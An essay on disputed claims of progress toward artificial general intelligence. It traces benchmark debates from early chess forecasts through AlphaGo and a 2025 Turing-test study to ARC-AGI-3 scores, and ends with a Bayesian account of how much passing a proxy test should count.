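# Moving goalposts in claims of progress toward artificial general intelligence, with protein-structure prediction as a case

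## What a claim of progress toward AGI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, human-level ability across many kinds of task. Definitions vary, sometimes widely, and people disagree about how to recognise such a system. The question comes up whenever a machine passes a test that people had thought hard. Some observers say that AGI is closer, while others reply that the test never measured general intelligence. Either side may accuse the other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after seeing the result. Chess programs, Go programs and chatbots have all set off this argument, as has AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

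OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation published Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to discover by playing. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. The foundation celebrated a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but wrote in the same passage that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how much the same scores prove, and running the games again would not have settled that disagreement.

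### The five parts of a milestone claim

A milestone claim is a public statement that a result is a step toward a larger goal, here general intelligence. It has five parts: a system, a task, a pass mark, an inference from the task to some wider ability, and an audience. People who make such claims rarely spell out all five, and any of them can change after the result is known.

The system is whatever took the test, which is rarely the model alone. It usually includes a harness, the software that sets the model's memory, tools and number of attempts. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide which notes to keep. The harness used for the 99.9% score also uses features that OpenAI designed to carry Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, reports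 that news coverage compared that score with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run under the standard harness. Part of the apparent leap between models therefore came from a change of software. The Next Web acknowledges that it printed the same comparison. OpenAI's published figures for other tests also changed. A Fortune journalist compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered metrics, including Astra's rate of false statements on one test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed the changes to noise, saying that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run.

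The task is what the system had to do. Testers can make it harder, drop questions that turn out to be faulty, or keep more questions private. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models on a composite index, rebuilt its index shortly after Astra's launch with harder tasks and more private questions. The firm said the private questions were meant to prevent gaming.

The pass mark is the performance that counts as success. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system needs on each level of a game with the median among people who completed that level. It drew those people from about 500 members of the general public, not selected for skill at puzzles. If it had recruited puzzle champions, the same play by Astra might have looked less impressive. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that a phrase like "better than the average human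 at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. Someone who specifies these after the result can change whether the system passed, even though its score stays the same.

A claim of progress toward AGI depends mostly on the inference from a test result to AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to handle a new kind of problem after seeing a few examples "a core aspect of intelligence." If that is right, a high score on a test of that ability is evidence that a system has one aspect of intelligence. The inference from there to AGI requires a further premise about what the other aspects are and whether the system has them.

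That premise is usually implicit in the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based only on task performance. It did not hold under those that rank systems by level of capability, compare them with the profile of human mental abilities, or measure how efficiently they learn. Under economic definitions the result was undecided, because evidence that the systems replace labour was lacking, and one sceptical position rejected the yes-or-no question. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are provisional, but it is harder to dispute that the answer can change while the evidence stays the same. A similar disagreement followed in 2023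 when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. On Aguilera Briones's reading, the parties largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list an "illusion of consensus" among the traps that talk of AGI makes worse.

The audience affects how much of a claim gets passed on. Brockman gave his view as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself was not officially calling the model AGI. Gizmodo carried a longer, more cautious version, in which Brockman found it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun and guessed that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time. A five-word greeting is easier to repeat than that.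 Praise is also easy to repeat without its context. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra's performance a "meaningful step change," which is compatible with his foundation's refusal to call the model AGI, but a reader who sees only the praise may not guess that the foundation refused. The audience also includes investors. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 explicitly to fund AGI research. That is a reason to want the other four parts of a claim from OpenAI in writing, though it does not make the claim false.

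### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that no balance of power would contain. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He cared whether such a system could do the work, and did not require it to be conscious or resemble a brain. He also thought AI would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. If he was right, any single date for the arrival of AGI would be rather arbitrary.

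Other researchers came up with the same term independently about five years later. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI," on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he later told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence." The editors had reservations about the existing term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI," seemed a poor description of a chess player as good as IBM's Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some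 years later.

Accounts differ on who coined "artificial general intelligence" and when. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly, while Goertzel credits Legg. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the middle of the 20th century, possibly through confusion with "artificial intelligence," which John McCarthy coined in 1955.

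The people around Goertzel wanted a new name for the field's original ambition. Voss and Jovanović write that "artificial intelligence" first referred to machines that could think, learn and reason as people do. This proved much harder than McCarthy had expected, and over the decades the field turned to solving one type of problem at a time. They argue that the intelligence in such work is mostly the programmer's, because a person finds an ingenious way to reach a particular goal and the resulting machine cannot adapt when the goal changes. Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that a main purpose of promoting the idea of AGI was to make it easier to attract funds or volunteers to his own projects, so potential backers were part of the audience for talk of AGI long before OpenAI existed.

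### Narrow and general, good and bad

A narrow system is one built or trained for one kind of task, however well it does that task. AlphaFold, which only predicts molecular structures, is an example. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Goertzel's 2014 definition, in which general intelligence involves achieving a variety of goals in a variety of contexts, and a generally intelligent system should cope with problems quite different from those its creators anticipated. Generality in this sense comes in degrees. Goertzel himself calls the word "general" problematic, since every real system is better at some problems than at others.

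How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, as Aguilera Briones summarises it, also separates performance from generality. It placed the frontier language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI," and reserved a later level, "Competent AGI," for what most people have meant by AGI. No public system had then reached that later level.

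"Progress" is ambiguous because it can mean a gain in performance or a gain in breadth. Making a calculator a thousand times faster improves its performance but brings it no closer to planning a holiday. A system that can attempt a hundred new kinds of task has moved toward generality, even if it does most of them badly. Many milestone claims rest on a gain in performance at one task but encourage listeners to infer a gain in breadth.

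Skill at one task sometimes does bring skill at others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that language is such a task. Language models are trained only to predict the next word of a text, but doing this well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has mastered it can respond to an open-ended range of requests. He therefore holds that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Musser points out that language is a distinct faculty in people, and that patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher of the older school, is unpersuaded because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet, and should learn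 far better from far less data. Agüera y Arcas at least proposes a mechanism by which skill at one task would produce skill at others, and anyone who claims that another task is a milestone toward AGI needs to propose one for that task.

### Benchmarks and proxies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on equal terms. Benchmarks share their main difficulty with student exams, to which Science News likens them. A law exam, for example, is a proxy test, a task that serves as evidence of a wider ability that the examiner cannot measure directly. AGI, on nearly any definition, is also such an ability, so every test for it is a proxy.

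A good proxy has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks this into checks that apply to both law exams and AI benchmarks. The test should cover the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to score. Its results should agree with an outside criterion, such as how well people who pass the law exam later serve their clients. Its scores should also correlate with measures of related abilities and show little correlation with measures of unrelated ones. A test can fail all these checks and still be reliable, meaning that it gives the same score every time.

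Proxies work tolerably well for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on others, a pattern that IQ tests rely on. Machines need not follow it, as the calculator shows. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, finds that models under test don't match the assumptions evaluators inherited from testing humans, and that even small, innocuous changes to the input can markedly affect performance. David Rein of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research made a similar point to Science News in 2025. A model that passes the bar exam or the medical boards gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy real conditions, because the exam was a proxy for abilities that occur together in human candidates. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, cites authors who consider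 it "dangerous and deceptive" to present any benchmark dataset as general-purpose. That seems too strong if the benchmark's makers say plainly which part of general ability they are sampling, but it fits a test whose name implies a wider range of abilities than it covers.

Benchmarks can also saturate, which means the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. With the harness that uses OpenAI's features, Astra scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3 at every reasoning setting, including none, so the test barely distinguishes the settings under those conditions. Saturation could mean that the best systems have the wider ability or that the test sampled too little of it. ARC Prize leans toward the second explanation for its own benchmark, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with outside a game.

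### Goalposts that move up and down

People usually complain about moving goalposts when a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence and critics then ask for something harder. The standard can also go down, when someone declares a goal reached using an easier measure than before. Musser sees both in the history of AI. For decades, the field responded to each advance by redrawing the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, and now the leading companies are trying to erase that boundary. Science News describes how the definition of AGI gradually shrank from any task a human can do, including making coffee and fixing cars, to tasks at a computer, and then to most "economically valuable" computer tasks. The definitions narrowed because robotics had lagged behind computing.

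Changing a standard can be legitimate, and an accusation of moving the goalposts is hard to prove. It requires evidence, preferably written, that the same person or body previously set a different standard. AI has many critics, and the one who was waiting for a machine chess champion in 1970 may not be the one who was unimpressed by it in 1997. ARC Prize has a fair defence by this measure. It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. If so, its refusal in September applied its existing standard. Brockman's greeting is harder to assess because it came with no pass mark to compare with an earlier one.

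## How chess, Go and conversation stopped counting as tests of intelligence

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard writes that whenever AI clears the bar for a human skill, "we raise it." His examples include chess, Go and conversation. He may be right about the general trend, but his "we" includes people who disagreed with one another from the start. Some people demonstrably changed their own standard after a machine met it, but they are rarer than he suggests.

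### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who replied "that's not thinking" whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers. The critics may have been different people each time, though, so we can't tell from her observation whether any one of them abandoned an earlier standard.

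The best-known statement of the effect, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet," misquotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler dates his "theorem" to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version describes how a research field's successes stop being called AI once they become ordinary software. Tesler's point was that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to it, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. If he is right, the effect is older than computers, and people who study apes or crows should encounter it too.

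Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, popularized the theorem by printing it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He used the short form about AI, but explained that once somebody programs a mental function, people soon stop treating it as an essential part of real thinking. That explanation was closer to what Tesler says he meant. Less than eighty pages later, Hofstadter made a forecast about chess that would make him one of the theorem's better examples.

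### Chess

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), was joint work with Allen Newell, who like Simon was a founder of AI. It contains four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would become the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. The fourth forecast concerned the place of computer programs in psychological theory.

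The evidence for this was thin, as Simon admitted. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the address at length, including his warning that there were still very few successful programs of the relevant kind. One had learned to tell the letter A from O. Another, by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, proved mathematical theorems. A third played "a pretty fair game of checkers," and several others could play chess at a rudimentary level.

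Simon treated the chess title as a marker of progress, not as the test of whether machines could think. He told the same audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched the range of the human mind. In another paper of 1958, however, Newell, Shaw and Simon explicitly gave chess a larger meaning. They wrote, about forty years before a computer beat the world champion, that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

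Others were unconvinced from the start. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, replied in March 1958 with a letter that Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reproduces in part. In the letter, Bellman offers a "fundamental principle" to those who wish to become "prophets with honor in their own time."

AI researchers enjoyed catching out the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus more than any other critic. In a 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, with two years left of the ten Simon and Newell had allowed. He was describing the programs of the day, but many people remembered the remark as a prediction that no program ever would, and they thought a program called Mac Hack had refuted him when it beat him in 1967. He argued that good players first see which part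 of the board deserves attention and only then count out moves, so their strength doesn't come from counting. A machine that wins by counting doesn't affect that claim about people. Dreyfus also expected counting to run into trouble as the number of possible positions exploded, and later machines proved him too pessimistic about that.

Hofstadter's forecast was bolder and easier to check. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, quotes it in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter answered no to the question of whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Programs that could beat anyone might well appear, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence," as temperamental as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He was plainly inferring general intelligence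 from skill at chess. Davis recalls that this inference seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may be deceiving him. His reaction suggests that even Hofstadter's admiring readers did not all accept chess as a test of general intelligence.

Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed in 1967 without a computer chess champion. Deep Blue, a later IBM machine that could only play chess, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch the following year. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* dates the deciding game to 11 May 1997.

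In September 1998, six years after Newell's death, the computer scientist William Rapaport, who was writing a paper on the Turing test, emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave the reference and added that the four predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He considered them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The chess prediction had come true thirty years late, so Simon was ignoring the date, which had been part of the forecast. He arguably lowered the goalpost by doing so, though his next line, "Some people never seem to learn," suggests that he knew how this sounded.

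Hofstadter's view changed in the opposite direction. In 1979 he held that a chess program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* excerpts a magazine profile in which he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks, "so what?" He says we learn nothing from the machine about how people play chess or how Kasparov sees a board. Once a program could beat the champion, he considered it a diversion, which on the face of it is moving the goalposts.

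Only one part of Hofstadter's position changed, however. His forecast had assumed that championship chess required general intelligence. After Deep Blue's success, he could either conclude that the machine was generally intelligent, which hardly anyone believed, or give up that assumption. He sensibly gave it up. He kept his view that AI research should explain how people think, which he says was self-evident to him when he was new to the field. According to the profile, he began to distance himself from AI almost as soon as he had joined it, long before Deep Blue existed.

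In a later interview, circulated under the title *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter says he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for anything to come near the human mind. Then machines began to reach goals he had considered unreachable, and he names the defeat of Kasparov and the later Go programs among the events that gave him pause. This is compatible with his earlier "so what?", because a machine that reveals nothing about how people play chess may still be a reason to expect machines to match other human abilities sooner. Still, he gives Deep Blue more weight in the interview than he did in the profile, and he is one of the few people in this history who changed his mind in the machines' favour.

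John McCarthy, who had named the field, disliked the direction of chess research well before Deep Blue won. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would produce a program able to beat the world champion within ten years. This happened eight years later, but he had not expected to learn much from it. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is small, breeds quickly and is cheap to keep. McCarthy thought chess had largely failed to fulfil its promise as an experimental animal because computer chess had become a sport and a commercial product, and both encouraged secrecy about improvements. Funders made the problem worse. McCarthy once persuaded an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that a student's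 thesis on pattern matching in chess positions was worth supporting, but the official asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support.

A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) made the same complaint in *AI as Sport*, published in *Science*. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila," which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach its level of play, and he took this as a measure of how little researchers understood the principles of intelligence.

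McCarthy described three human methods that chess programs largely lacked. First, people look only at the more promising moves. Chess programmers had largely given up such selection around 1969, because fast computers could examine every move and the early selective programs sometimes threw out good ones. (McCarthy later added a note that Deep Blue did some selecting deep in its search.) Second, people use analogies between positions. Programs had stopped doing this, so they spent most of their time rejecting the same bad moves millions of times. Third, people divide a board into regions, such as the king's side and the queen's side, think about each somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. McCarthy thought that people would play chess on a board 8 squares by 32 almost as well as the ordinary game, while the programs of 1997 would play badly because they couldn't search deeply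 enough.

He wanted tournaments that severely limited computation, for instance to one second per move on a machine of a single design. In 1989 he had suggested that judges pick critical positions and see which program found the answer after looking at the fewest possibilities. He had therefore published the standard he applied to Deep Blue eight years earlier. He wasn't hostile to the machines, either. The 1989 draft describes the AI effect when it criticizes philosophers who make dogmatic assertions about what computers can't do "or why it does not count if they do."

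Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue, believes that chess keeps its role as a "laboratory of cognition," which is close to what Kronrod originally wanted from it. Writing about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system that taught itself the game, he acknowledges that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue and that the contest between people and machines ended for good soon after 1997.

### Go

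Once computers could win at chess, Go became the game they could not play well. McCarthy had already explained why in his 1997 review. A chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361, so a Go program could not examine everything and would have to select. He believed that dividing the board into regions was also "absolutely necessary", and nobody knew how to make computers do it well. McCarthy claimed that programmers working on Go would have to supply a mechanism that people use on all problems, not that a Go champion would be generally intelligent. His argument gives a reason why success at one game might matter elsewhere, and most milestone claims do not give one.

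The forecasts people remember are about when machines would win. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best human players at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed about ten. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Both men had overestimated how long it would take. But predicting when a machine will win does not commit anyone to a view of what the win would mean, so neither Hut nor Coulom had to retract a claim about that.

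McCarthy died in 2011, before AlphaGo played, and his more interesting prediction turned out half right and half undecided. AlphaGo did select, using neural networks to propose promising moves and judge positions, but nobody at DeepMind wrote a procedure for dividing the board into regions. Perhaps the trained networks did something equivalent, or perhaps Go never needed it. The score of four games to one can't settle which, because it measures only how well AlphaGo played, and McCarthy's claim was about how a program would have to play.

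We know roughly what people said after the match, but less about who said it. For *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, Simmons (2023) interviewed Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, who began discussing the subject while AlphaGo was beating the world's top players. Santoro remembers that people often seemed defensive and that the talk would drift towards what AI could not yet do. Monin remembers people dismissing each advance as only mimicry and pattern matching. He points out that people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts, so anyone making this objection would need to explain why the same habits don't disqualify us. These recollections describe a general mood, and they don't identify anyone who had promised before 2016 to regard a champion Go program as intelligent.

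Béchard, in Scientific American, treats the match as another example of the rising bar. In Béchard's joking account, the idea of AGI emerged when it was no longer enough for Deep Blue and AlphaGo to beat people in their own areas, and they also had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. The joke is fair to some critics, but it is doubtful as history, because the demand for breadth came before the successes it supposedly belittled. The endpoint Simon described in 1957 was a machine that could handle problems across the whole range of the human mind, and the people who popularised the term AGI in the 2000s saw themselves as returning to the field's original ambition. Anyone who called AlphaGo narrow in 2016 because it could play only one game was applying a standard nearly sixty years old.

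Of the three tests, Go has the weakest evidence for a moved goalpost. Many people said it would take longer, and many said afterwards that it was only a game. But no one in the public record treated winning at Go as a test of general intelligence and later changed their mind, as Hofstadter did with chess.

### Conversation

Conversation was always a more ambitious test than a board game. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and called it the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can raise "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" (Turing, quoted in Jones and Bergen, 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*), so the machine needs more than a single skill. Turing suggested that if people could not tell the two apart, they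 would have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent.

Critics objected to the test long before any machine came close to passing it, so most of the possible reactions to the 2025 result were already in print. Jones and Bergen cite critics from 1964 and 1995 who thought the test too easy, because human judges are fallible and readily see a mind in simple programs. Critics writing in 2000 thought it too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person need only be honest. A 2009 survey of the debate counted more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments.

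Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated it with 158 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as witness. The interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with two witnesses in side-by-side windows, one another participant and the other an AI system, and then said which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

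The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each language model was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a share of 50%.

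| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators took it for the human about three times in four, more often than they chose the real person they were talking to at the same time. The judges were not simply guessing, since ELIZA scored low. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was taken for the human 36% of the time, and the undergraduates in particular could usually tell it from a person.

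One objection is that the persona is a trick. Jones and Bergen picked it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so the system that passed was a model together with a carefully chosen set of instructions. They call the question of whether the model or whoever wrote the prompt deserves the credit "a distinction without a difference," arguing that a model could be trained to behave that way without a prompt. They add that superficial style can make a machine fail but can't by itself make it win, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. That reply seems too quick, because the human witness was a stranger typing short messages for a few minutes, and style may be most of what an interrogator can judge in that time. Interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason for their verdicts.

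Turing's own numbers complicate the question of who has moved the goalposts. He set no pass mark, but he forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. That corresponds to a win rate of at least 30% in the table. GPT-4.5 without a persona reaches that rate across the two groups combined, though not among the undergraduates, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, comes within three points of it among the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen required that interrogators do no better than chance, so the test GPT-4.5 passed was considerably harder than one that used Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

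The questions put to witnesses suggest that the test had come to measure social behaviour more than knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games involved questions about knowledge or reasoning, like Turing's examples from chess and arithmetic. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. The model was accordingly prompted to adopt a persona with no expansive knowledge of the world and not to pretend to any. Turing had expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, but by 2025 it also had to hide how much it knew. Several people picked ELIZA as human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

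Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness." They suggest that intelligence was the biggest obstacle to seeming human in Turing's time, whereas other differences now stand out more. They also propose harder versions, with longer conversations, expert judges or rewards for judging correctly. They say without reservation that GPT-4.5 passed the standard test, and they want the new versions in order to answer other questions, such as whether a model could keep up a long deception, so it would be unfair to call this moving the goalposts. Béchard observes that the achievement barely made the news, and he thinks this is because the standard had moved. Another possible explanation is that by 2025 many people had chatted with language models for years, and a five-minute test was unlikely to change the view they had already formed.

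### Whether news about AI changes people's standards

Histories of this kind can show what prominent people said, but not how commonly people change their standards or whether progress in AI causes the change. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested experimentally, in five studies with 5,111 participants, whether reading about advances in AI alters which traits people consider essential to being human.

They began with a list of twenty traits. Ten were abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, doing computations and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans and included having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and having a personality. According to Simmons, 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI were on each trait. The raters put humans ahead on all twenty, including computation, but the gap was small for the shared traits and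 large for the distinctive ones.

For the main test, the researchers had about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive traits. In further studies, the researchers tested whether this happened merely because participants had been thinking of something non-human in human terms, or because they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

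Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits that machines now share, but participants rated logic just as essential to being human as before. This counts against the strict form of Tesler's theorem, which holds that an ability stops being intelligence once a machine has it. Participants instead rated the other traits as more essential, which lowered logic's relative standing. If critics of AI behave the same way, one of them could sincerely deny having moved the goalposts and still care less about chess than before.

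The shift may also be modest. An experiment with about 400 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, and at that size the two groups' answers would overlap almost entirely. The result is therefore good evidence that news about AI moves people's ratings in a particular direction, but weaker evidence that it transforms anyone's idea of humanity. It is also only indirect evidence about tests of intelligence, because the participants rated what is essential to being human and were not asked to set a standard for a machine. A person may think love is essential to being human without thinking it has anything to do with intelligence. The participants were not surveyed again a year later to see whether the new ratings had lasted.

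Santoro and Monin acknowledge that timing also limits their study. Their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by news about AI. The list of traits is also dated. Humour and personality were classed as distinctively human, but by 2025 a model with a dry, introverted teenage persona persuaded most of its interrogators that it was the human in the conversation. Anyone repeating the study would first have to ask people again which traits they think machines lack.

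## When changing the test is justified

Hofstadter could honestly stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence because he had learned something about the test from Deep Blue. Inferring general intelligence from chess skill had once looked reasonable. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, points out that the only known chess players in the early days of computing were people, who can do many other things. Programmers then built decent chess programs using methods that had very little to do with general intelligence.

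A proxy test can lose its value when a system passes it. The questions are no easier than before, but people have discovered a way to answer them without the wider ability the test was meant to measure. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey, lists, as one property of a good test, that it should not need to change as technology and knowledge change. That standard is hard to meet with only one task. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) notes that every single-task test assumes its task requires general intelligence, and accepts that some tasks may be "downgraded" later.

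### How much a pass should count

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow)

The prior odds are the odds that a system is general before anyone sees the test result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(pass | general) is the probability that a general system would pass the test, and P(pass | narrow) is the probability that a narrow one would. A pass affects the odds only through the fraction P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow). If general and narrow systems are equally likely to pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

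The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the prior odds that a system is general are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A general system would pass the test 90% of the time, and people believe narrow systems pass only 1% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 90, so a pass raises the odds to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. If somebody then shows that narrow systems pass half the time, the ratio drops to 1.8, and the same pass raises the odds only to 1.8 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

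| How often narrow systems pass | Probability after a pass, starting from 1% | Probability after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

The system's score is the same in every row. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) summarises Samuel Messick's account, in which validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to its interpretation, and new evidence can break that connection. The last column is for someone who started out less sceptical. Two people can agree entirely about a test and still disagree about the system that passed it, without either of them having moved the goalposts.

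P(pass | narrow) is easy to underestimate when a test is new, because there may be no narrow system good enough to try it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two faults that can make it higher than people think: a test may leave out part of the ability it stands for, or irrelevant factors may influence the score. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a common example of the second fault, shortcut learning, in which a system learns statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons.

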